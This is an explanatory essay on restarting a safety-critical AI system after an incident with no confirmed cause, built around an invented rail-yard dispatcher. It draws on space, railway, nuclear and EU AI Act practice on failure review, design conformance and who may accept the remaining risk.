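# Showing that an AI system still conforms to its design after an incident with no confirmed cause

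## What has to be shown when the cause is unknown

When a safety-critical system fails, engineers normally find the cause, correct it and return the system to service. If they cannot find the cause, whoever decides whether the system may run again must rely on evidence about the system. Much of this evidence concerns design conformance, the agreement between the system as it now runs and the specification, configuration and behaviour that its owner accepted when it entered service. Railways, airlines, space programmes, nuclear plants and makers of medical equipment have faced such decisions for decades. Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face them too, but their systems change more often and the correct behaviour is harder to write down.

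In an invented case, a freight railway uses an AI system to direct movements in one of its yards. The system is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to follow instructions and write replies. It reads drivers' requests, checks an electronic register of tracks closed for maintenance, and sends each driver an instruction by radio message. One afternoon it tells a driver to push eleven wagons onto track 7, where four people are replacing a rail. The driver sees them and stops. The logs show nothing wrong with the servers, the register lookup or the format of the instruction. That evening engineers give the same request to a duplicate of the system several dozen times, and it never picks track 7. Trains are queueing outside the yard, and the operator wants to restart the system.

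### Faults, failures and causes

Engineers use "fault" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a defect, which may lie dormant for years. When some condition activates the fault, the result is an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. If the error spreads until the system does the wrong thing for its users, that is a failure, and one system's failure can become a fault in the next. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls these three steps activation, propagation and causation, building on the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. In the yard, the instruction to use track 7 is the failure. Nobody has found the fault, which could lie in the model, in the register, or in the connection between them.

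The space industry has a usable set of terms for causes. *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (2011), which Hecht wrote with a group of American space contractors, defines the direct cause as the event or condition that makes the failure inevitable, and the root cause as the ultimate cause, whose removal would have prevented the failure. In Hecht's example, the direct cause is a bad solder joint, and the root cause might be a design that hides the joint from inspectors, a badly trained technician or a failing soldering iron. Repairing the joint fixes that one box but leaves open whether other boxes from the same workshop have bad joints too. Hecht still counts finding the bad joint as a large reduction in risk, because it narrows the possible root causes to a manageable number.

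An unverified failure is one that investigators cannot trace to the system or to the test equipment, usually because it does not happen again. An unknown root cause leaves a smaller gap. The failure repeats well enough for investigators to locate it in the system or in the test equipment, and only the underlying reason stays hidden. The difference matters for a restart. With an unknown root cause, the operator has something to replace, fence off or watch. With an unverified failure, the operator has a suspicion and nowhere to attach it. (Hecht also has a term "unknown direct cause", but his glossary applies it to failures that investigators cannot place on either side and his later discussion to failures that they can, so it is better avoided.)

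The yard incident is an unverified failure. No test equipment was present, but everything the system connects to (the register, the radio link and the clerk who types in the closures) plays the same part. The engineers cannot tell whether the trouble arose in the system or in something it connects to. If the duplicate system had picked track 7 every time a request mentioned eleven wagons, they would have had an unknown root cause instead, because they would know that the failure was in the AI system but not why it happened. An operator who acts too quickly can also turn an unknown root cause into an unverified failure, which is the harder case. Hecht counts a power cycle or a software reboot as a break in the configuration under investigation, and he warns that breaking it too early can leave a failure unverified. If yard staff rebooted the system in the first few minutes to get the wagons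 moving, whatever it held in memory at 14:06 is gone.

One complication in applying these terms to AI is that a learned model seldom has an identifiable faulty part like the solder joint. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says it is often very difficult, or meaningless, to attribute a failure to a particular part of a model or to the numbers inside it. The report calls the notion of a fault in such a component contestable, and it uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent, a looser sense than Laprie's. So an unknown root cause would be a disappointment in an electronics workshop, but it may be the normal result when the failure lies in a model, even if the failure can be reproduced on demand.

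The other complication, which predates AI, is that an accident may have several contributing factors and no single root cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on this idea from systems safety, a branch of engineering that explains accidents by the interactions among people, equipment and organisations. A thorough investigation of the yard could therefore still find no single cause. "Cause unknown" may mean that the investigators missed something, or that they were looking for a single cause when there was none.

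### Three separate claims

Suppose the operator now announces that its engineers have checked the system and found it in order. That sentence could mean any of three things:

- **Identity:** the running system is the one that the operator accepted.
- **Compliance:** the running system still meets its specification.
- **Adequacy:** the specification itself rules out the incident.

Design conformance covers identity and compliance, but not adequacy. Most of the trouble in restart decisions comes from treating conformance as if it also covered adequacy.

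The operator checks identity by comparing the system with the baseline, which is the recorded configuration and test results of the accepted system. The operator can rely on last year's acceptance tests only if today's system is the same one. If the comparison after an incident finds a wrong file, the operator has a possible cause and an obvious remedy. If everything matches, unauthorised change is ruled out as an explanation, and a restart brings back exactly the system that sent a driver towards four people.

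Showing that a system is identical to the one that was accepted does not prove that it meets its specification. Acceptance tests only sample a system's behaviour, so the yard system may have breached its specification from the first day in some situation that no test included. A system with a new server program is no longer identical to the accepted one, but it may still meet every requirement.

Testing a system against its specification cannot show whether the specification itself is adequate. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure as occurring either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Engineers draw the same distinction between verification, which is checking that they built the system right, and validation, which is checking that they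 built the right system.

The yard example shows how identity and compliance can both hold while adequacy fails. Suppose the specification forbids any movement onto a track that the system's latest lookup lists as closed, but allows the system to reuse a lookup for ten minutes to spare the register's overloaded server. The clerk enters the closure of track 7 at 14:02. At 14:06 the system issues its instruction based on a lookup from 13:58, when the track was open. The log doesn't distinguish reused lookups from fresh ones, so it looks normal. The duplicate system, started that evening, consults a register that now lists the closure, so it behaves safely every time. Every component did what its designers intended. Engineers could confirm identity and compliance, restart the system, and have the same incident recur on the next busy afternoon.

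Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients and used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because of structural inequalities in the United States, Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The model would have passed a check against its specification, which was in effect to predict cost. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target had introduced it.

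A component that has performed well under one set of assumptions can be dangerous under another. The same paper describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

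Kroll and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, so accidents can happen even when every component meets its functional specification. If they are right, repairing the AI system's specification is not enough, and the operator also has to look at how the clerk, the work crew and the driver interact. This limits the adequacy claim, because a specification that rules out the track 7 incident may still allow many other accidents. The claim is still useful, because checking whether the specification excludes one known event is a much smaller task than checking whether the system is safe, and an operator can hope to finish it.

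### Which parts have to conform

Adelard counts everything that is active while an AI system runs as part of the system, not just the model. This includes the monitoring equipment, user interfaces, connected IT systems and data sources, sensors and operators. For a system built on a language model, five parts need attention first, and the yard provides an example of each.

| Part | What it is in the yard system | How it could depart from the accepted state |
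|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns a request into an instruction | The supplier substitutes a newer model under the same name |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, pass requests in and pass text out | An update changes how the software shortens long requests |
| Instructions | The standing text that precedes every request and contains the yard's rules | A manager rewords one rule to settle an unrelated complaint |
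| Tools | The register lookup and the radio-message function, which the model can call | The lookup starts to return an empty list, not an error, when the register is busy |
| Connected data | The register's entries and the track plan | Builders finish a new siding that the plan does not yet contain |

An operator who holds the weights file can compare files to establish whether the weights have changed. Checking the rest of the system is less straightforward. Weights and serving software are fixed parts, which stay the same until someone replaces them. Instructions, tools and data belong to the system's context, which is everything outside the fixed parts that affects behaviour, including the wording of a driver's request. An operator can record an approved version of the instructions and of each tool, but it cannot freeze the register, which has to change to be useful. For connected data,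 conformance can only mean that the data come from the accepted source, in the accepted form, and within the accepted age limit, which was the weak point in the yard.

Anyone who has to rebuild the weights also needs a record of how they were produced. Adelard asks for configuration control over the training data, the algorithm and the training process as well as the finished model, because even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. A developer who repeats the training from slightly different materials produces a different model, and the old test results do not apply to it.

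### The specification that a learned model lacks

Showing that a system complies with its specification requires having one. The assurance case for conventional safety software assumes a complete specification, which describes the expected behaviour for any input or sequence of inputs. Adelard argues that a learned model usually cannot have one, because organisations use AI for tasks that call for judgement, where there may be no single correct output or where nobody knows it in advance. If someone could write a rule that gave the right output for every input, a programmer could implement it as ordinary software, and there would be little reason to train a model.

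Developers state the requirement at a high level, such as "identify humans within an image", and then assemble training data that fit it. Because the data drive the behaviour, they become the specification in practice. There are then two specifications, one in the designer's head and documents and one implicit in millions of examples, and Adelard expects them to be inconsistent in places. An investigator cannot consult the implicit one to find out how the system should have handled a request for eleven wagons at 14:06.

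A further consequence is that people may disagree about whether a failure occurred. A model can meet correctly stated requirements in a way no one anticipated, and an observer may then be unable to tell an unusual solution from a malfunction. The track 7 instruction was clearly a failure, since people nearly died, but it would be unclear whether an instruction to send a train the long way round the yard was one.

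The argument shows that nobody can write down the right output for every input, but people can still recognise certain wrong outputs. The rule "never send wagons onto a closed track" is as precise as any clause in a conventional specification. Learned systems can therefore have partial specifications, which cover prohibitions well but describe good work poorly. Three kinds of document usually fill in the rest.

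A behaviour policy states in ordinary language what the system should and should not do. A sentence such as "put the safety of people on the track before punctuality" applies even to requests that its writers never imagined, but two careful readers can apply it differently. Adelard warns that high-level requirements are prone to unconsidered edge cases and subjective reading.

Acceptance thresholds are numerical. An AI component will not be right on all possible inputs, so it will fail any requirement worded as an absolute. Adelard concludes that a workable requirement has to state what level of performance is acceptable and on which range of inputs. The level can differ by type of error. A model that looks for structural defects in photographs might have to do better on large defects than on small ones, and its users might tolerate false alarms more readily than misses. A system can therefore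 cause an incident and still meet its threshold. If the yard's operator accepted the system on the condition that it issue no more than one unsafe instruction in 10,000, and it has issued 40,000 instructions, then up to four unsafe ones fall within the requirement. The one that sent wagons towards the work crew is not evidence of non-compliance, and the system is performing better than its terms of acceptance require.

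Defined operating conditions, which engineers of autonomous vehicles call the operational design domain, state where and on what the system is meant to work. Adelard includes the ranges of the inputs, their distribution and the context of deployment. The model's behaviour outside these conditions is unspecified, so an incident there is better evidence of how the operator used the system than of whether the system conforms to its design. It can be hard to decide whether an incident happened within the conditions. "Adequate lighting", for example, is difficult to check for a given photograph, whereas "a register lookup no more than ten minutes old" can be checked by comparing two times, provided that the log records them.

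These documents make compliance a weaker finding for a learned system than for a railway signal, but they also let the operator test adequacy while the cause of the incident is still unknown. The yard's engineers can compare the prohibition on closed tracks with the allowance for ten-minute-old lookups and see that together they permit an instruction like the one on track 7, whether or not that is what happened. They can close that gap before any restart. Review boards have their own rules for closing an investigation that ends without a cause, and a gap like this is one of the few concrete findings they can get from one.

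## What regulators and review boards ask for when no cause is found

Engineers can rarely repair a spacecraft after launch, so the space industry needed rules for unexplained test failures. Railways and nuclear plants needed similar rules for equipment already in service. Spacecraft engineers mainly ask whether the remedy will keep working, while railway engineers ask whether the equipment still matches its design. Both refer the decision to more senior people when no cause is found.

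### Rating the remedy as well as the cause

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and flies robotic spacecraft for NASA, gives each problem or failure report two ratings. JPL's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes the method and lists Viking, Voyager and Galileo among the programmes that used it.

The first rating measures the effect the failure would have had in flight. A 1 means a negligible effect on the mission, a 2 a significant one, and a 3 a major loss of performance or a catastrophic effect on safety. Engineers ignore redundancy when they choose the number, so a failed radio gets the same rating whether or not the spacecraft carries a spare.

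The second rating combines what the engineers know about the cause with how far they trust the correction.

| Rating | Cause | Corrective action | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determined with confidence | Effective, in place and verified | Minimal |
| 2 | Not determined with confidence | Considered effective against the observed symptom | Minimal |
| 3 | Known and understood | Doubts remain, or it treats only the symptom | Some |
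| 4 | Not determined with confidence | Uncertain | Some |

A report becomes a "Red Flag" when its effect rating is 2 or 3 and its second rating is 3 or 4. A major failure with an unknown cause and a trusted remedy (3 and 2) therefore carries no flag, while a major failure with a well-understood cause and a doubtful remedy (3 and 3) does. This makes sense if the aim is to stop the failure from recurring in flight, because knowing the cause usually helps engineers design a remedy but doesn't protect the mission by itself.

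Rating 2 is the weak point because it is hard to be confident in a remedy for an unknown cause. JPL's summary chart describes this rating as "No possibility of recurrence", but the full definition requires only that engineers consider the remedy effective against the symptom they saw. If the cause is known, a remedy that treats only the symptom gets a 3. Read loosely, these definitions could let engineers who know less about a failure get a better rating for the same repair. Rating 2 is defensible only if the remedy stops the symptom regardless of its cause or removes every plausible cause.

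A project can still launch with a Red Flag, but the project manager, and the contractor's project manager if there is one, must sign a statement that covers the symptom, cause, effect, possible impact on the mission and corrective action, with the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Later formal reviews and monthly management reports also cover the flagged report. Before launch, managers look at all the flagged reports together, since risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination. JPL expects fewer than 5 percent of reports to need a Red Flag. Reviewers rate any report left unrated for 60 days, so no one can avoid a flag just by not rating a report.

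Engineers who did not write the report also check it. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, the project's system engineers review every report with an unknown cause, whether flagged or not, and reliability engineers then review it again. On one mission, these reviews changed the risk ratings of 25 percent of the reports that contractors submitted. A quarter of the changed reports, about 6 percent of the total, concerned significant or Red Flag problems. One mission is weak evidence, but it suggests that the people who built a component should not make the final judgment about how well they have fixed it.

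JPL also requires the item to pass the test it failed. This is reasonable after repairing a known defect, but it proves much less after an unverified failure, because the item would probably have passed anyway. Hecht similarly warns that the absence of a failure after a remedy does not prove that the remedy worked.

The freight yard's near miss, for example, has an effect rating of 3. Nobody was hurt, but only because the driver saw the work crew, and crediting the system for that would go against the spirit of the redundancy rule. The second rating depends on what the operator does before the restart.

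| Action before restart | Cause | Ratings | Red Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the system matches its baseline and change nothing | Unknown | 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Add a sentence to the instructions telling the model to take care over closed tracks | Unknown | 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Add a separate program that makes a fresh register lookup and blocks any instruction onto a closed track | Unknown | 3 and 2, if the register was correct at the time | No |
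| Prove that an old lookup was to blame, and cut the permitted age from ten minutes to two | Known | 3 and 3 | Yes |

The blocking program scores 2 only if the closure of track 7 had reached the register by 14:06. Otherwise, the program would have read the same wrong record and let the instruction through. The engineers therefore have to establish from the register's own log what it contained at 14:06, which they can do without knowing why the AI system chose track 7. The last row is more uncomfortable for an operator. Even a successful investigation ends in a flag, because a clerk could close a track one minute after a lookup and the system could still send wagons onto it.

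### What a failure review board does

JPL's ratings apply to a report that is nearly ready to close. Hecht's guidance covers the whole process, starting when something goes wrong in a test. It puts a failure review board, led by senior staff, in charge of directing the investigation and deciding when it is finished.

Once people are safe, the first duty is to preserve the evidence. Investigators photograph the equipment, record the time and test conditions, restrict access to the area and check that the data systems saved what happened before and after the failure. They begin with steps that disturb nothing, and the board reviews any plan to take things apart. Hecht's examples show how easily a careful technician can destroy a clue. Loosening a bolt makes it impossible to find out whether it was tight enough, and pulling a connector apart without a sheet of white paper underneath may lose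 the speck of debris that caused a short circuit. The equivalent evidence in the yard is the stored conversation, the register's replies and the exact version of each program, which staff should copy before they restart anything.

The board then tries to locate the source of the failure. If the evidence points to the test equipment, the failure does not count as a spacecraft failure, provided that it did not overstress the flight hardware. A failure in the flight equipment with no known direct cause remains a threat, as does an unverified failure. Hecht lets the programme's tolerance for risk decide whether each needs a separate investigation, but he advises boards to give unverified failures extra scrutiny and to concentrate on how likely the failure is to recur and with what effect.

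His checklists make this advice more concrete. One has 13 questions for an unverified failure, including whether anyone tried to reproduce it with an identical configuration, how much trouble-free testing has followed, and whether the crew could work around a recurrence during the mission. Another question asks whether the team considered any troubleshooting steps and then dropped them because of cost or schedule. This is useful because teams sometimes report that they could not find the cause when they stopped looking too early. Another checklist, for failures whose direct cause is unknown, has 15 steps, and an independent reviewer has to sign each one, including those the team marks as not applicable.

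The longer list also includes the question of which functions might have failed unnoticed during the anomaly because of how the test was set up. This could be the most productive question at the yard. The incident came to light because four people happened to be standing on track 7. The system may also have sent wagons onto other closed tracks when they were empty, which the operator can check by comparing the system's past instructions with the register's history of closures.

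### Replacing everything that might be at fault

When the exact cause stays unknown, engineers can fall back on worst-case change-out, which means replacing every component that could have produced the failure. If they have identified all of those components and the new parts are sound, the fault is no longer in the system, even though nobody learned which part contained it. This is one way to lower a failure's JPL rating from 4 to 2.

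The method can be expensive, and Hecht's checklists cover the effects of a replacement on the schedule and on completed tests. Removing a part may also damage nearby parts. Because of these drawbacks, Hecht warns against ending an investigation early, since a team that does not know the cause may have to deal with every possible cause.

Worst-case change-out works best against a defect in one particular item, such as a cracked joint or a contaminated relay. It helps much less with a design error, because the replacement has the same design. Most of the suspected causes in an AI system are design errors. If the yard's engineers delete the weights file and install a fresh copy, they rule out only a corrupted file. Installing a different model would change the design, but the system would then behave differently, very little of the old test evidence would still apply, and the operator might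 also have to satisfy separate rules on modified systems. The technique is more useful for the parts around the model. The operator could replace the register connection, the radio function and the server with a few days' work.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

A board can close a case without a root cause if it has made all reasonable efforts to find one and a thorough analysis shows that the programme can accept the consequences for the mission. Hecht recommends that a senior board decide unless the failure occurred at a very low level of the system and would have very minor consequences. Such a board typically consists of chief engineers, directors and vice-presidents from across the company. If the problem could affect several products, the case may go to an enterprise-wide board.

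Many customers state that only they may accept a failure to meet their requirements, usually through a formal waiver, so the manufacturer's board can recommend only temporary acceptance while the waiver is processed. The board's closing papers also include any dissenting opinions. For the yard, the closest arrangement would be for the railway company's senior safety managers to decide after hearing from the AI supplier, rather than leaving the decision to the shift manager while trains are waiting outside.

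ATK, a rocket motor maker that contributed to the guidance, scores a proposed root cause as strong, medium or weak on seven elements, including whether engineers have defined the worst case, how much margin remains, and whether the assessment rests on data or on "gut feel". Few causes score well on all seven, so a board may accept one on a preponderance of evidence. The guidance has no comparable threshold for proceeding when no cause is found. It requires that the risk be acceptable and that the right people accept it.

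### Wrong-side failures on the railway

Railway signalling engineers design equipment so that most faults stop trains. A wrong-side failure is a fault that makes the railway less safe. Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Signalling Irregularities and Wrong Side Failures* (2010) gives examples such as a signal that shows a less restrictive indication than it should, a level crossing that does not operate for an approaching train, and a track circuit that fails to detect a train. A track circuit runs an electric current through the rails and detects a train when its wheels short out the current. A track circuit's failure to detect a train led to the 2009 collision near Fort Totten station in Washington.

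The first step is to take the suspect equipment out of use and disconnect any signal route that would bring trains towards it. In Britain, Network Rail's *Signal Maintenance Testing Handbook* (2023) requires staff to treat every report of a wrong-side failure as genuine until proven otherwise. Managers may postpone the tests only if an operations manager asks and a senior signalling engineer agrees, and staff must still assume that the failure was real. The yard's operator would therefore have to stop using the AI system to direct trains, or at least prevent it from sending any without a person's approval, until the investigation ended.

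Network Rail's testers then collect accounts from the driver and signaller, and data from cameras and loggers. They must check the logger's clock against a known time and confirm that the logger could record the relevant events accurately. The yard's log would fail the second check because it cannot show whether a lookup was reused.

The tests follow written guides and run in two stages. In non-destructive tests, testers look, listen and measure without disturbing anything. Destructive tests may change the state of the equipment and make it impossible to reproduce the fault, so a second, more qualified engineer has to authorise them. Network Rail's guide for track circuits contains 46 non-destructive steps and 17 destructive ones. In the early steps, testers note the weather, the type of train and any work going on nearby, and look inside relays for moisture or insects. Later they count the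 wires against the diagram and place a test resistance across the rails, normally every 15 metres, to confirm that the circuit would detect a train at each point.

A tester may find the fault quickly if it is still present, but if it has disappeared, only the full range of steps, on the correct circuit, can reveal it, according to Network Rail. The second engineer, who takes no part in the physical testing, also has to confirm that the wording of the original report did not influence what the testers set out to disprove. A report that reads "the AI chose the wrong track" might easily have this effect, because testers might examine the model and not the register.

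### When the railway's tests find nothing

If testing finds no fault, the case goes to what Network Rail calls a Level 3 engineer, who decides what to do next. This is typically a signal engineer with more expertise, and must be someone independent of the testing so far. Under the handbook's table of who may sign equipment back into use, a Level 2 tester can generally do so if the testers have found the fault; otherwise, only a Level 3 engineer can.

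| Failure | Fault found | No fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing signal lens | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Warning system in the cab gives the "clear" bell at a caution or stop signal | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Track circuit that controls a signal shows clear with a train on it | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Signals clear for two conflicting routes | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The most dangerous failures require the same level of authority whether or not the fault is found, because a mistaken diagnosis could kill people just as a missing one could. The yard incident resembles the last two rows more than the first two, so by analogy the operator would need its most senior engineers whatever the investigation found.

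The handbook also deals with pressure from managers. Equipment stays out of use until the investigators are satisfied with the results, and staff are to report any undue pressure to an independent party. Once the investigators release the equipment, operations staff decide whether to accept it into normal service.

Australian practice comes closer to stating what the evidence has to show. Under Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Guidelines for Irregularity Inspection and Testing to Determine Cause* (2005), the investigating engineer has two routes to a return to service. Either the engineer has conclusively identified and corrected the cause, or the engineer has verified the integrity of the signalling. The second route involves tests like those that engineers use to commission new equipment, and the aim is to verify conformance with the design and the installation standards. The engineer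 signs personally and is accountable for certifying that the signalling is safe. (The 2010 procedure keeps both routes, although its short list of steps for restoring equipment starts with "Identify and rectify the cause", which could mislead a reader in a hurry.)

This is the clearest statement in any of these procedures that showing design conformance can substitute for finding a cause. This approach works for signalling because there are detailed circuit diagrams and control tables, which state the conditions under which each signal may clear, and an engineer can test each condition. The yard's operator has a table like this for the register lookup and perhaps for the radio function, but not for the model, so only part of the system could return to service this way.

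Integrity in this sense also does not show that the design is adequate. The Australian Rail Track Corporation acknowledges this problem. It reasons that if equipment that has worked correctly then fails, something must have changed, and the first possibility it lists is a set of operating conditions that a deficient design does not protect against. Network Rail's track circuit guide also tells testers to consider a possible design error, in one line after the 63 tests, but neither source sets out a method for finding one.

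The assumption that something must have changed is also less reliable for AI systems. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the yard system could receive the same request, register reply and instructions twice and send the wagons to a different track the second time. An investigator who insisted on finding a change might spend months looking for one that never happened.

### Restarting a nuclear reactor

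US nuclear practice puts more weight on understanding the event. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the automatic emergency shutdown failed at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other plants about the failures in its *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983). "ATWS" stands for anticipated transient without scram, a foreseeable disturbance during which the reactor does not shut down as it should. According to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, two circuit breakers had jammed because improper maintenance had left their trip mechanisms badly worn. The plant had restarted between the two events.

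That July the NRC wrote to the owners of every operating reactor in the country. *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) asked for a post-trip review programme to ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, are "fully understood prior to plant restart". At Salem, the breakers' failure to respond mattered more than the reason for the original disturbance. A review that explained the disturbance but ignored the breakers would have let the plant restart with breakers that could fail again.

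The NRC also asked owners to report on their ability to collect the necessary data, and expected that some would have to change their event recorders or plant computers. An owner that did not intend to adopt one of the actions had to give a safety reason. "Fully understood" was therefore the aim, and each owner had to describe the programme and procedures it would use to achieve this.

The restart at Salem depended on more than knowing the cause. In its April 1983 safety evaluation, the NRC (1983) treated identifying the cause and the verification tests as separate items, alongside maintenance procedures, operator training and the plant's management. The NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* includes the regulator's own role in restart decisions among the matters for its staff to address afterwards. The yard's operator could separate the cause from the tests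 in the same way with little effort. One file would hold whatever the engineers learn about the cause, and another would hold the evidence that the protective parts of the system respond correctly.

US plants also make operability determinations. When staff find that a safety-related pump or valve is degraded or no longer matches its design, they decide whether it can still perform its required safety function. They can often do this without knowing how the defect arose. If a pump has lost a tenth of its flow but needs only half of the original flow to satisfy the safety analysis, the plant may be able to keep it in service while engineers look for the cause. However, this method requires a measurable defect, and there may be none after an unverified failure.

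*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) adapts the idea to AI. It treats operability as deterministic, so engineers check that a given input leads to the required output. It treats functionality as probabilistic, so they estimate how often the system fails for each range of inputs. (This is the paper's own usage, and plant staff may distinguish the terms differently.) In the yard, a deterministic requirement would be that the system never names a track that the register lists as closed. To assess functionality, engineers could group the test requests by the time since the last closure and estimate a failure rate for each group. A higher failure rate in the group under ten minutes would point to the old lookups, but an overall average might hide it.

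Valiaveedu also supports running a conventional, rule-based system alongside the AI, ready to take over when the risk rises. He calls such systems "Guardian Angels". The blocking program in the yard is a small version of this idea, with the advantage that engineers can test it with the methods they already use for signalling.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what must happen after a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, according to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on the reporting duty. The Act singles out "high-risk" systems for stricter requirements, for instance because they are safety components in certain products or infrastructure. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

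The provider does not need a confirmed cause before it reports. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, says the reporting deadlines start once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An unverified failure can easily meet that test. In the yard's case, the AI system sent the instruction, so the engineers can hardly deny that it was probably involved.

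According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, providers must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The near miss in the yard would probably not count as a serious incident, because the driver stopped in time. The Act is less demanding here than railway practice, where a wrong-side failure must be reported even if no train was near.

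After the report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 73* page also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The railway's rule about destructive tests is similar, but it requires the tester to get authorisation from a more senior engineer, while an AI provider only has to tell the authorities what it intends to do.

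The wording leaves another gap because it refers to alterations made in the course of an investigation, while Taylor Wessing summarises the rule as a general ban on such alterations before the authorities know. An engineer who rushes out a fix on the evening of the incident, or a supplier whose scheduled update replaces the model, could destroy the same evidence without investigating anything. A cautious provider would follow the broader reading and keep a complete copy of the system before changing it, which is far easier with software than with hardware such as a signal relay.

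The reporting duty in Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The original date arguably still stands for Article 73, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

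Article 73 sets no standard of proof for restarting a system when the investigation finds no cause. It requires corrective action, but does not specify how confident the provider must be that the action will work, or whether verified conformance is an acceptable substitute for a cause. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that reports often lead to regulatory measures, which may follow within seven days. Regulators can therefore keep a system out of service, but they have no test for when to let it back. AI laboratories that have restarted models after incidents have had to set their own conditions.

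In the meantime, a provider can borrow methods from the older industries. JPL's ratings are the easiest to adopt because they require only an honest judgement about the remedy and a manager willing to sign for the remaining risk. The Australian route of verified integrity requires more, starting with a record of the system's condition when the operator accepted it and a set of repeatable tests.

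## Commissioning tests and checks that the running system is the accepted one

A commissioning test shows that a system was built and installed as designed, and that it worked on the day of the test. It cannot show that the system will still work a year later, after parts have aged or been replaced. Repeating the test after an incident shows whether anything it measures has changed, and any change gives engineers a possible cause. If the result is the same, they can rule out many causes, but only among the things the test measures, and some serious signalling failures have involved things that were not measured.

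### What a signalling test covers

Sydney Trains' *Inspection and Testing of Signalling* (2021) describes how testers verify, before new or altered equipment enters service, that it physically matches the design, functions as designed, and is fail-safe, meaning that a fault leaves it in a safe state. In the physical checks, testers confirm that each terminal has the right number of conductors (a wire count) and that spare terminals have none (a null count). They also follow the wires of an existing circuit by hand to make sure that it agrees with the drawing (a correlation check), and look for temporary wiring and equipment left over from earlier stages of the work.

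Function tests check each signal and set of points against the control table. A design integrity test covers similar ground but starts from the railway's operational requirements and signalling principles, so it can expose a mistake in the table itself. Wire counts mainly check identity, function tests check compliance, and design integrity tests check adequacy. An operator who repeats only the function tests after an incident leaves identity and adequacy largely unchecked.

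Sydney Trains also acknowledges that testers do not try out every fail-safe feature. For some features, it relies on the approved design and on inspections, continuity tests and wire counts. For computer-based control systems, testers confirm that the site has the accepted versions of the hardware and software and the correct version of the site's own data. Someone independent of the work must inspect and test that data.

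### Clapham Junction

The 1988 accident near Clapham Junction in London shows why testers count wires as well as try out the signals. On the morning of 12 December, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one and then struck a third train coming the other way, killing 35 people and injuring nearly 500. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the collision to a wire left over from an old circuit. Technicians should have disconnected it at both ends, but one end stayed attached to a fuse. The other end lay loose beside a relay that should have registered a train. It touched a metal contact and fed current past the relay, so the signal did not turn red when a train was on the track ahead.

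The signal could have passed a function test until the loose end touched the contact. A wire count at the fuse would have found one conductor too many, whether or not the two were touching. Hidden's inquiry called testing "the last defence" and gave it its own chapter.

The inquiry exposed serious deficiencies in how the railway managed the design, modification, testing and commissioning of signalling. Simon French, chief inspector of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), recalled these deficiencies in *Report 19/2018* (2018) and called the accident a turning point in the history of the country's railways. The processes that followed are still in use. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) explains that designers must produce drawings for all new work, including the intermediate stages of a long project. Maintenance staff who replace a part like for like follow a shorter process,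 with a correlation check, an examination of the component and a test afterwards.

RAIB has nevertheless investigated six incidents in which people misapplied the design standards or testing processes introduced after Clapham. It found no lack of commitment to safety among the staff or their organisations. The staff had passed assessments in the correct processes but did not follow them.

### How test wiring stayed in service at Waterloo

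One of the six happened at London Waterloo in August 2017, while engineers were rebuilding part of the station and testing the altered signalling in stages. They used a test desk that fed the signalling simulated inputs in place of those from trackside equipment. Designers changed the signalling after the desk was designed, and the mismatch caused a problem during testing. According to RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), staff worked around the problem by adding wiring that bypassed the required safeguards. RAIB's presentation slides of the same title describe eight lengths of blue wire that appeared on no wiring schedule. The wires had proper terminations and identification collars, so an inspector looking for poor workmanship might well have passed them.

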